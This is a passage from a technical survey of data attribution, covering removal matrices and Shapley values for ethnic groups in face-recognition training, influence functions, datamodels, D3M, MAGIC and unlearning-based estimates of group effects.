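| African | 93.38 | 91.92 | 92.78 | 89.95 |
| Indian | 94.88 | 94.02 | 94.68 | 93.78 |
| Asian | 94.22 | 92.95 | 93.00 | 93.00 |
| Caucasian | 96.67 | 95.60 | 95.77 | 95.70 |

For African faces, which people are kept matters more than losing half of them. Performance drops by 0.6 points with the most representative half and by 3.4 with the least representative half. Indian faces show a smaller difference in the same direction. For Asian and Caucasian faces, the choice makes almost no difference. Almost all the Asian people had scores close to the maximum, so the two halves may have been too similar.

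BUPT's unreliable ethnicity labels could explain part of the African result. The classifier will tend to give low scores to people wrongly labelled as African, so the least representative half will contain more of them than the other half. Keeping the least representative half leaves fewer African faces than are labelled African.

They also used the scores to shrink the whole dataset. In one version, they removed 7,000 of the 28,000 people, preferring to remove those with few photographs and low scores. Average accuracy fell by 0.06 points, compared with 0.94 when they removed the same number at random. Disparity fell from 1.21 to 0.96, and accuracy on African faces, the lowest of the four groups, rose slightly. This method also keeps more photographs than random removal does, so representativeness alone doesn't explain its advantage.

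The number of photographs per person also matters. Another experiment in *Rethinking Common Assumptions* started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person. The researchers then gave one group 12,500 more photographs, either five more of each person or ten each of 1,250 new people. With one exception, adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people. A group's share can therefore mean its share of people or its share of images, and the two can lead to different conclusions about how much data the group needs.

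### Separability inside the model

Accuracy on African faces rises steeply with their share of the training data, while accuracy on Asian faces hardly depends on theirs. Alloula and colleagues propose a general reason for such differences, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A group's score should depend on its share only if the model represents that group's examples differently from other groups'. If the representations overlap, what the model learns from one group also applies to the others.

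Their mathematical bound covers only the low sensitivity of groups with similar representations. To test whether well-separated groups are more sensitive, they used coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments, and divided each dataset in several ways, for example by sex, ethnicity, year or type of image. For each division, they varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, retrained the model at each step, and fitted a straight line to the scores. On the real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 points as the group's share goes from 0 to 100 percent.

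They first checked more familiar explanations. A group might benefit most from a larger share if it was rare in the original training data, if the original model did badly on it, or if its labels were unbalanced. None of these factors consistently predicted the slopes. For instance, patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original chest X-ray data, but giving them a larger share didn't improve the model's predictions for them.

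The distance between the groups' representations did predict the slopes. The correlation also held when Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, though its strength ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Groups defined by properties of the images, such as the angle of an X-ray, were usually further apart than groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity.

A straight line can hide a jump near zero, like the one for African faces. Alloula and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines to shares between 0 and 10 percent, and the correlation remained.

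A correlation doesn't prove that separation causes the sensitivity. Alloula and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for representing the groups differently. The penalty reduced the separation by about 13 percent, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is the predicted direction, but the slope was so small to begin with that the result is only weak support.

Alloula and colleagues ran a more useful test on two large models that other teams had trained on more than a million medical images each. They measured the separation between groups and predicted that balancing the new training data by type of image would help more than balancing it by sex or race. As predicted, balancing by procedure or X-ray view raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The researchers warn that developers could misuse such findings as an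 excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

The breast-scan study by Huti and colleagues allows a rough check of the hypothesis on other data. If two groups are equally common and a classifier can tell them apart with accuracy a, the total variation distance between them is at least 2a − 1. Huti and colleagues used breast-scan measurements to predict whether a patient was Black or White with 61 to 63 percent accuracy, so the distance is roughly 0.22 or more. Under the hypothesis, Black patients' results can therefore depend on Black patients' data.

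Huti and colleagues trained models to predict tumour type, using four sets of measurements. Averaged over the four, accuracy on Black patients was 60.3 percent when the training data included Black and White patients, 57.0 percent with 325 White patients only, and 60.8 percent with 101 Black patients only. The Black-only training set gave better results than the White-only set despite being less than a third as large, but the test set included only 102 Black patients, so the difference amounts to about four people. Tumour types also differed in frequency between the groups, which could account for some of the separation. Alloula and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing only examples with the same label.

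## Training on every combination of groups

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a model on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface. Removing the Indian photographs from the full dataset lowered accuracy on African faces by only 0.6 points. When the African photographs had already been removed, removing the Indian ones as well lowered it by another 3.4 points. The effect of removing a group therefore depends on which other groups are in the training set. A removal matrix covers only removals from the full dataset, so measuring this dependence requires models trained on the other combinations.

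### Redundant and complementary groups

Suppose a model scores 50 percent with no training data, and 90 percent after training on group A, group B or both. Removing either group alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero, but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this for single examples. In an idealised setting where one example of each kind is enough, every leave-one-out value is zero if every kind occurs at least twice.

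Groups can also be complementary. If the model scores 90 percent when trained on both A and B, and 50 percent otherwise, removing either group lowers the score by 40 points. The two contributions add up to 80 points, twice the 40-point gain from having both groups. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a case like this to show why a team can't pay every member their full marginal contribution.

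Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built an arithmetic task that has both properties. A typical question starts from 2 and applies +4, +7 and +3 to reach 16. Groups that teach the same step are redundant, and groups that teach different steps are complementary. Let $z_j$ be 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. If the model needs at least one group from each of the sets $G_1, \dots, G_k$, it answers correctly when

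$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Big[1 - \prod_{j \in G_i}(1 - z_j)\Big] = 1.$$

The left side is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$ for two interchangeable groups and $z_1 z_2$ for two groups that the model needs together. Both expressions contain the product $z_1 z_2$, so no fixed score for each group can reproduce either result.

### Averaging over every order

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among players in the early 1950s. For training data, the players are the groups. The experimenter adds them to the training set one at a time, trains a model after each addition, and credits each group with the rise in the score when it joins. A group's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Let S(T, h) be the score on group h of a model trained on the groups in T. With K groups in total, the Shapley value of g for h is

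$$\phi(g,h) = \sum_{T \not\ni g} \frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[S(T \cup \{g\}, h) - S(T, h)\big],$$

where the sum runs over every set of groups T that doesn't include g, including the empty one.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in T come before g. Four groups have 24 orders. Group g comes first in six of them, so its gain over no data has a weight of 1/4. Any particular group is the only one before g in two orders, for a weight of 1/12, and the same is true of any particular pair. Group g comes last in six orders, so its gain over the other three groups has a weight of 1/4. That last gain is the contribution in the removal matrix. With four groups, the Shapley sum for g has eight terms. Leaving one group out measures only one of them, as Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) point out for teams of language models in *Compositional RL*.

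Shapley values add up to the total gain, which is the score with all the data minus the score with none. When groups are added one at a time, each group's credit is the change in score it produces, so the credits add up to the total gain in any order. A group's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum. Contributions from removal are each measured from the full dataset, so they need not add up to any particular total.

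In both invented examples, A and B each have a Shapley value of 20. The group added first gets all 40 if the groups are redundant, and the group added second gets all 40 if they are complementary. So the Shapley values alone don't show whether two groups can replace each other or are useless apart, but the removal matrix does.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) justifies the formula with three conditions. Data that never changes the score gets zero. Two sources that have the same effect on every combination get equal values. If the score is a sum of separate scores, the values add up in the same way. The Banzhaf value, which gives every combination the same weight, also meets all three conditions, so the paper isn't quite right that they determine the formula up to a constant. Shapley's weights are the only ones that meet these conditions and also make the values sum to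 the total. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) points out that a user who only wants to rank the data doesn't need that last requirement.

### The fifteen face models

The earlier comparison of removal matrices used the models that Kolla and Savadamuthu trained on three or four groups. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the models they trained on one or two:

| Training data | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
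|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 89.83 | 78.75 | 86.77 | 86.15 |
| Asian | 71.32 | 89.23 | 81.22 | 79.73 |
| Caucasian | 74.50 | 77.73 | 92.38 | 84.33 |
| Indian | 73.88 | 78.42 | 83.92 | 88.40 |
| African + Asian | 92.50 | 92.52 | 90.87 | 89.38 |
| African + Caucasian | 92.78 | 82.48 | 95.35 | 90.37 |
| African + Indian | 92.25 | 83.38 | 90.43 | 92.93 |
| Asian + Caucasian | 79.68 | 93.20 | 95.17 | 88.57 |
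| Asian + Indian | 79.77 | 92.17 | 88.27 | 92.48 |
| Caucasian + Indian | 81.28 | 84.20 | 94.67 | 92.97 |

No combination of the other groups works as well for African faces as African photographs do. A model trained on all three other groups scores 83.05 percent on African faces, well below the 89.83 percent of a model trained on African photographs alone. For Indian faces, training on any two of the other groups works better than training on Indian photographs alone, and training on all three scores 92.05 percent, compared with 88.40 percent for Indian photographs alone. These combined sets are two or three times as large as the Indian set, but they contain no one labelled Indian.

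Calculating Shapley values also requires a score for a model with no training data. Guessing gives 50 percent on this test, though an untrained network might do slightly better. If it scored 54 percent, every Shapley value would fall by one point and the ranking would stay the same.

The calculation for the value of Caucasian data to Indian faces looks like this:

| Groups already in the training set | Score before | Score after adding Caucasian data | Gain | Weight |
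|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00 | 84.33 | 34.33 | 1/4 |
| African | 86.15 | 90.37 | 4.22 | 1/12 |
| Asian | 79.73 | 88.57 | 8.84 | 1/12 |
| Indian | 88.40 | 92.97 | 4.57 | 1/12 |
| African + Asian | 89.38 | 92.05 | 2.67 | 1/12 |
| African + Indian | 92.93 | 94.45 | 1.52 | 1/12 |
| Asian + Indian | 92.48 | 94.23 | 1.75 | 1/12 |
| All three | 94.72 | 95.48 | 0.76 | 1/4 |

$$\phi = \frac{34.33}{4} + \frac{4.22 + 8.84 + 4.57}{12} + \frac{2.67 + 1.52 + 1.75}{12} + \frac{0.76}{4} = 10.74$$

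Repeating this for every pair of groups gives the next table. The contribution from the removal matrix follows each Shapley value in brackets.

| Training group | To African faces | To Asian faces | To Caucasian faces | To Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 21.1 (11.8) | 8.9 (1.1) | 11.6 (0.9) | 11.6 (1.3) |
| Asian | 7.1 (1.1) | 18.2 (8.8) | 9.3 (0.7) | 9.0 (1.0) |
| Caucasian | 8.5 (1.3) | 8.6 (0.5) | 16.2 (4.9) | 10.7 (0.8) |
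| Indian | 8.0 (0.6) | 8.6 (−0.3) | 9.9 (0.4) | 14.1 (3.4) |

For African faces, the Shapley values add up to 44.85 points, the full rise from 50 to 94.85 percent. The contributions measured by removing one group at a time add up to only 14.8 points, which leaves two thirds of the rise unassigned. For Indian faces, those contributions add up to 6.5 of 45.5 points, which leaves 86 percent unassigned.

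The two methods give consistent results on how much each group depends on its own data, and in both, Indian faces depend on it least. A group's own data supplies 47 percent of the total gain on African faces, 41 percent on Asian faces, 34 percent on Caucasian faces and 31 percent on Indian faces. If the four groups' data were interchangeable, each group would supply 25 percent.

The methods give different results for which groups help the others. For Indian faces, Caucasian data ranks last by contribution but third by Shapley value, ahead of Asian data. For African faces, Indian data also moves from last to third. Across the twelve cross-group entries, the correlation between Shapley values and contributions is only 0.17. When each group's Shapley values for the other three are added up, African data ranks first (32.1), followed by Caucasian (27.9), Indian (26.6) and Asian (25.4). In the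 same study's removal matrix, Asian data ranks second and Indian data ranks last by a wide margin.

Chance may explain some of this. Each contribution is the difference between the results of two training runs, while a Shapley value combines the results of 15. If all the models have equal and independent random errors, the error in a Shapley value is a little over a third of the error in a contribution. Huber and colleagues' removal matrix, which comes from separate training runs, gives the same order for the four groups as these Shapley values. That is some reason to trust the Shapley ranking more than the ranking from Kolla and Savadamuthu's removal matrix, though the gaps between the last three groups are small on either measure.

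### Dropping a group or sharing the credit

A developer who wants to know what happens if a group withdraws its data should look at the group's contribution. The Shapley value of Indian data for African faces is 8.0, but withdrawing that data from the full dataset lowers performance on African faces by 0.6 points. In the calculation above, 8.6 of the 10.7 points come from a model trained on Caucasian faces alone, which nobody would use if they had the other photographs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) objects that Shapley values based on retraining describe an average over many models, while people usually care about the one they deploy.

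A high Shapley value can hide harm. The only negative contribution in the matrix is from Indian data to Asian faces, at −0.3, but its Shapley value is 8.6. The −0.3 may well be chance. Even if a group's data did damage a finished model, though, its Shapley value could still be strongly positive, because small training sets dominate the average.

Shapley values are better suited to sharing credit, for example when several hospitals pool their records and want to divide the income from the resulting model. If two hospitals had equivalent records, leave-one-group-out would give each a contribution of zero, and paying them nothing would be unfair if the model would fail with both removed. Shapley values would give the two equal shares, but equal sharing can be unfair too. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data packager who copies a dataset and adds nothing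 to it. Because the copy is as informative as the original, the packager receives half of the value.

Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter draws the groups. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shell company attack, in which an owner can often raise the total value of its data by splitting it among several subsidiaries. In the redundant example, A and B have 20 points each. If B splits into two halves and either half is enough to reach 90 percent, the three groups share the points equally and get 13.3 each. A loses a third of its value and B's owner now has 26.7 points, although the data is the same.

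A researcher can cause the same problem unintentionally by dividing "Asian" into East Asian and Southeast Asian. Lee and colleagues avoid it by calculating a Shapley value for each example and adding up the values within each group. Contributions measured by removal don't have this weakness, because deleting A leaves the same examples however the researcher labels them.

### Removing two groups at a time

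Removing every pair of groups, as well as every single group, is a middle course that can reveal redundancy without training on every combination. Write C(gk, h) for the loss on h when the experimenter removes both g and k. The extra loss is

$$C(gk, h) - C(g, h) - C(k, h).$$

It is positive if the two groups are redundant, zero if their effects add up, and negative if they are complementary. It is 40 points in the redundant example and −40 in the complementary one.

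With four groups, the models trained on two groups are also the models with a pair removed. There are six pairs and four test groups, and the extra loss is positive in all 24 cases. It is largest when the test group loses its own data and one other group's:

| Faces tested | Pair removed | Sum of the two separate losses | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | African + Indian | 12.4 | 15.2 |
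| Asian | Asian + Indian | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Caucasian | Caucasian + African | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Indian | Indian + African | 4.7 | 6.9 |

Indian photographs appear useless for Asian faces when the training set includes Asian people, but they add 3.1 points when it doesn't. A developer who had dropped them because of the −0.3 in the removal matrix would have lost data that helps when Asian photographs are missing.

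However, these combinations differ in both size and variety. Training on all four groups uses four times as many people as training on one, and it also involves more parameter updates. The scaling law predicts an extra loss from size alone. The next table shows a test of this prediction on faces whose own group remains in the training data, averaged over all four test groups.

| Other groups removed | Average loss (points) | Relative to removing one | Scaling law with q = 0.6 |
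|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Three | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The value of q is chosen to fit the ratios, but a single value fits both. So the redundancy among the other groups looks like ordinary diminishing returns, which doesn't require the network to learn the same specific things from, say, Caucasian and Indian photographs. Training every combination on the same total number of people, such as 7,000 from one group or 3,500 from each of two, could separate the effect of variety from that of size.

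Removing groups in pairs can also fail to reveal redundancy. If three groups are interchangeable, removing any two of them changes nothing, so the extra loss is zero for every pair. Closely related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and French could form such a set in a language corpus.

### When there are many groups

The number of training runs, with one seed each, grows very differently in the three designs:

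| Number of groups | Each group removed once | Single groups and pairs removed | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K + 1 | 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 | 2^K − 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,023 |
| 22 | 23 | 254 | 4,194,303 |

For four groups, training on every combination costs only three times as much as a removal experiment. For more than about ten, researchers have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample. Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders, add the sources one by one in each order, and average the gains. They stop early in an order once the score is close to that of the full dataset, and count the remaining gains as zero. (Heidari and colleagues instead fit a formula to a sample of combinations. On their arithmetic task with 24 groups, about 1,000 of the 16.8 million combinations were enough to cut the prediction error by 89 percent compared with a formula that simply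 adds up group scores.)

Ghorbani and Zou used their method on 146 demographic groups of hospital patients, defined by sex, race and age. The model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital with 58.4 percent accuracy. Older patients' data had higher values than younger patients', women's data tended to have higher values than men's, and data from racial minorities had lower values.

A small group can have a low Shapley value even if each of its records is very useful, so low values for minority patients don't show that their records are less informative. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are many sources, a source's value is roughly proportional to its number of examples multiplied by a measure of how usefully its data differs from the rest. The value also depends on how the model is scored.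 Accuracy over all patients gives little weight to a small group's own results, where its data probably helps most. Calculating separate values for each test group, as in the face table, avoids this weighting problem, but the values still depend on how many examples each group has.

Ghorbani and Zou also calculated values for 22 British health centres whose patients' data had been used to train a model that predicts cancer. For colon cancer, the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Older people were more likely to get the disease in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham there was no significant age difference between patients with and without it (p = 0.14). Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the centre's unusual patients made the model's predictions worse. This is plausible, but the 3,180 patients in the training data averaged only about 145 per centre, and a real age difference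 can easily fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

The ranking of the centres also changed with the type of model. Across ten cancers, the average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, and 0.32 between logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour method. A centre's data may therefore be valuable for one type of model but of little value for another.

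## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Retraining a large model without each group in turn usually takes too much compute. Researchers instead use training data attribution, which predicts from an already trained model how it would have turned out without some of its data. The best predictions are now very accurate when the missing examples are few and random, but much less reliable when a whole group is missing.

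### Influence functions

Statisticians developed the oldest method, the influence function, in the 1970s. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta),$$

where n is the number of training examples and ℓ(z_i, θ) is the model's error on example z_i. The gradient ∇ℓ(z_i, θ̂) lists how that error would change if each parameter increased slightly. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Some examples would fit better if a parameter were higher and others if it were lower, and the two sides balance.

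If one example's weight drops a little below 1/n, the examples' weighted gradients no longer cancel at the old minimum, so the minimum moves. It moves only slightly if the average loss rises steeply on all sides, and further if the loss is nearly flat. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how steeply the loss rises. Its inverse converts the remaining gradient into a shift of the parameters.

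Removing a set of examples S means lowering each of their weights from 1/n to zero. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at the same rate all the way. Let $L_h$ be the average loss on the test examples of group h. Its predicted change is the parameter shift multiplied by the gradient of $L_h$:

$$L_h(\hat\theta_{\text{without } S}) - L_h(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L_h(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

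The symbol ⊤ means the first gradient is written as a row, so the product is a single number. A positive number means that h's loss rises without S, so S helped h. Contributions follow the same sign convention but are measured in accuracy instead of loss. After calculating $\nabla L_h^{\top} H^{-1}$ once, a researcher can estimate the effect of any deletion on h, and so fill a whole column of the removal matrix.

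Assuming a constant rate works poorly for large groups. One example is a model that only predicts the average of its training values, with half the squared error as its loss. If the experimenter removes a share α of the data, the formula gives 1 − α times the true shift in the prediction. This is 99 percent of the shift when 1 percent of the data is removed, 75 percent when a quarter is removed, and only 28 percent for a source as large as Kvasir-Capsule, which has 72 percent of the data. The ranking of the groups would still be correct if they were all the same size.

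The formula also adds up one number per example, so its estimate for removing two groups together always equals the sum of its estimates for removing each. It therefore misses the effects of redundancy between groups, such as the extra loss in Kolla and Savadamuthu's face models when two groups were missing at once.

### Tests on coherent groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much these problems matter in practice. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets that included hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 subsets, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing similar examples, such as ones that shared a feature or belonged to the same cluster. Then they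 retrained the model without each subset.

The predicted and actual effects ranked the sets in nearly the same order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.89 and 0.99. This held for single test examples and for the loss on the removed examples, which is the closest equivalent of a group's own contribution. The predicted sizes were often far off, and the formula usually underestimated the effect.

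Groups that arose naturally gave similar results. In one dataset, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote a second one to follow it, to train a model that judges whether the two agree. The correlation between workers' predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the type of text. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence on the model's performance, even though the most prolific worker wrote 35,000 of the 392,702 examples. Workers who helped with one type of text often hurt performance on another, so a single score for each worker would have hidden the differences that a removal matrix shows.

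Koh and colleagues also proved that the correlation can fail. When the removed examples are copies of a single one, the true effect is larger than the estimate by a factor of up to about

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

where σ_max is the greatest curvature of the summed training loss in any direction, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The factor is high when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. If it is about the same for every group, the ranking survives. If some groups are much harder to replace than others, it doesn't. With artificial data, they even produced estimates with the wrong sign.

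This is a serious problem when estimating how much a group's own data helps it, and the formula can fail most badly for the groups that depend most on that data. In the salary model without its other features, cities A and B each have only their own intercept. Training sets A's intercept to balance A's examples, so their gradients nearly cancel and the predicted effect of removing them all is close to zero. But no other data determines that intercept, so without A's examples the penalty pulls it to zero. With 1,000 examples from A and λ = 10, the true shift is 101 times the estimate.

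### Neural networks

For a network with 10 million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The loss also has many minima, and training may not end exactly at any of them.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with retraining for six pairs of dataset and model, most of which used neural networks. Each removed set consisted of a training example and its nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs, and usually contained 400 examples. The standard formula's correlation with retraining was strong on handwritten digits but near zero on the hardest pairs.

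They improved it by adding a term for pairs of examples. If δ is the estimated parameter shift and $H_h$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_h$, the extra term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_h\, \delta.$$

Since δ is a sum over the removed examples and appears twice in the term, the term contains a product for every pair of examples. The product is usually positive for similar examples with the same label, so the estimated harm from removing ten of them is more than ten times the harm from removing one. Adding the term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. But δ itself is still additive. In the salary example δ is nearly zero, so the extra term would be too.

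### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a model's output directly from the list of examples in its training set. The usual form is linear. For a test example z and a training set D, the prediction is

$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z),$$

where the coefficient τ_i(z) is the amount that training example i adds to the output on z.

The direct way to find the coefficients is regression. The researcher draws a random subset of the training data, trains a model on it and records the output on z. After many repetitions, the researcher fits a regression with one variable per training example, equal to 1 if the subset included that example and 0 otherwise. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the regression has 50,000 coefficients to estimate, so this takes a very large number of training runs, even if the regression assumes that most coefficients are zero.

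With groups instead of single examples, there are few coefficients, so the 15 face models of Kolla and Savadamuthu are enough to demonstrate the method. Suppose we fit a linear datamodel to their scores on Indian faces, counting a model with no training data as scoring 50 percent. The coefficient for Caucasian photographs predicts that removing them lowers the score by 7.3 points, but removing them from the full dataset lowers it by only 0.8. The coefficient is larger because the regression gives every combination of groups the same weight, and Caucasian photographs are very useful when there are few others. If we fit the datamodel only to the full dataset and the four datasets with one group missing, its coefficients are exactly the contributions in the removal matrix. A datamodel meant to predict removals should therefore be fitted to subsets that are close to the full dataset.

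TRAK, a widely used shortcut, avoids the regression. It calculates the gradients of a trained model's outputs, shortens them by random projection, and combines them in a formula similar to the influence function. The result varies between training runs, so researchers average it over several models.

### Finding the examples that hurt the worst-served group

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used TRAK to choose which training examples to delete, aiming to raise worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the model serves worst). The method needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data.

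They first average the coefficients over the validation examples in each group g, which gives τ_i(g), the estimated value of training example i to that group. Each training example then receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the original model's loss on group g. Groups with a higher loss get more weight. With two groups whose losses are 1.0 and 0.2, for example, the weights are 69 and 31 percent. A negative score means that the example is likely to do harm, mostly to the badly served groups. They delete all such examples and retrain.

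The usual alternative is to balance the groups by deleting random examples from the larger ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for four tasks whose training data contains a misleading pattern.

| Task | All training data | Balancing by deletion | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old (faces) | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Blond or not (faces) | 45.9 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
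| Relation between two sentences | 67.2 | 67.8 | 76.0 |

In the first task, old men and young women outnumber old women and young men by four to one. Balancing removes 30,000 of the 50,000 images, whereas D3M gets its improvement by removing about 10,000. Elsewhere, Jain and colleagues give the saving as a factor of 2.4. D3M's advantage over balancing is large in two tasks and under 2 points in the others. Balancing can also be done without deleting images. When Jain and colleagues sampled all groups equally often and kept the dataset the same size, worst-group accuracy on the age task was 75.6 percent, the same as with D3M, although this method requires group labels for the training data.

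Many of the images with the worst scores were mislabelled. For example, some people labelled as young with grey hair were platinum blond. The researchers also tried deleting five whole categories with low average scores, such as young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4 percent, which was 7 points lower than when they selected individual examples, so some of the deleted images were evidently useful. A negative entry in a removal matrix could likewise come from a minority of mislabelled examples in an otherwise helpful group.

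Retraining confirmed that the selected examples were harmful, but Jain and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing a demographic group or how well the coefficients predict the size of an effect. The coefficients also take a lot of compute. TRAK typically averages across 100 models, each trained on half the data, while a removal experiment on four groups with three seeds needs only 15 models.

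### Differentiating through the training run

The methods so far approximate the influence function of a neural network. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates it exactly for a particular training run. Training is a series of updates, and each example's weight affects every update that uses the example. MAGIC works backwards from the final loss through all the updates and adds up these effects with the chain rule. The result is the rate at which the final loss would change with each example's weight.

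The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers delete many random subsets of the same size, retrain without each one, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For an image classifier with 1 percent of the training data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

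The scores drop as the deletions get larger, because even an exact rate of change predicts the effects of large changes poorly. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran MAGIC on the same type of image classifier with ten seeds. It scored 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. On a small language model, it scored above 0.99 for both deletion sizes, but there they attributed only a short fine-tuning stage. Removing one ethnic group from BUPT-Balancedface deletes a quarter of the data, all of one kind, which is a much larger change than any of these.

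Predicting one quantity with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. Chen and colleagues point out that the quantity can be any weighted combination of test losses, so predicting the average loss on a group takes only one calculation. A full removal matrix for four groups would still take as much compute as 12 to 20 training runs, while measuring it by retraining takes five. MAGIC saves compute when there are many training groups and few test groups. For example, estimating what each of 100 languages contributes to performance on Swahili would take the equivalent of three to five runs instead of 101.

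These estimates can also fail over long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a whole run of 30,518 updates, the numbers grew so large that 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth of these numbers kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Over stretches of 100 updates, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

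Even a perfect prediction of this kind applies only to one model, trained from a particular starting point with its examples in a particular order. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds or settings, and the rankings were almost unrelated (correlations of at most 0.09), although patterns for whole types of data did recur. Learning about the dataset rather than one model therefore requires averaging the predictions over several runs.

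The results of the retraining used as the standard also need to be averaged over seeds, because they vary with the seed. For the removal of random subsets, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes repeating each retraining with several seeds. In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effects of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, took 2,550 training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates the noise from seeds and corrects for it, reproducing the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

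### Predictions for whole groups

Few studies compare predictions with the actual removal of a meaningful group. Murata and colleagues did so for image generators, using machine unlearning. They took the model trained on all groups and briefly trained it further to forget one of them. The training objective pushed the model's outputs for the forgotten images towards those for similar images in other groups, while keeping its outputs for the remaining groups unchanged. This method produces a new model rather than an influence estimate, so it doesn't assume that effects add up.

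The method was tested on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. For each of 2,048 generated images, it ranked the classes by how much less likely it estimated the image would be if that class were missing from the training data. This ranking was then compared with the one from models retrained without each class.

| Method | Picks the same top class (%) | Rank correlation over all ten classes | Hours |
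|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 72.7 | 0.27 | 2 |
| DAS (gradient-based) | 71.6 | 0.27 | 35 |
| Visual similarity to each class | 66.2 | 0.25 | under 0.1 |
| TRAK | 11.8 | 0.03 | 31 |
| Actual removal | – | – | 208 |

Unlearning is about 100 times as fast as retraining and usually finds the most important class. But checking which class an image resembles does nearly as well, probably because a generated cat depends mostly on photographs of cats. The correlation for the full ranking is low, at 0.27. With 16 artistic styles and a larger generator, unlearning picked the right top style for 45.6 percent of images, and the correlation was 0.24.

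These methods identify large own contributions in the removal matrix fairly well but estimate cross-group ones poorly. For unlearning, the objective may be partly responsible. If removing dogs makes a model worse at drawing cats, the requirement to leave cats unchanged suppresses that effect. Noise in the retrained models could also lower the correlation, since small effects are hard to rank.

In a second comparison, Lee and colleagues used four types of arithmetic data: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and computer code. They deleted one type at a time during eight passes through the data, with three seeds, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random blocks. They tested the model on 200 problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order it had never trained on.

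| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

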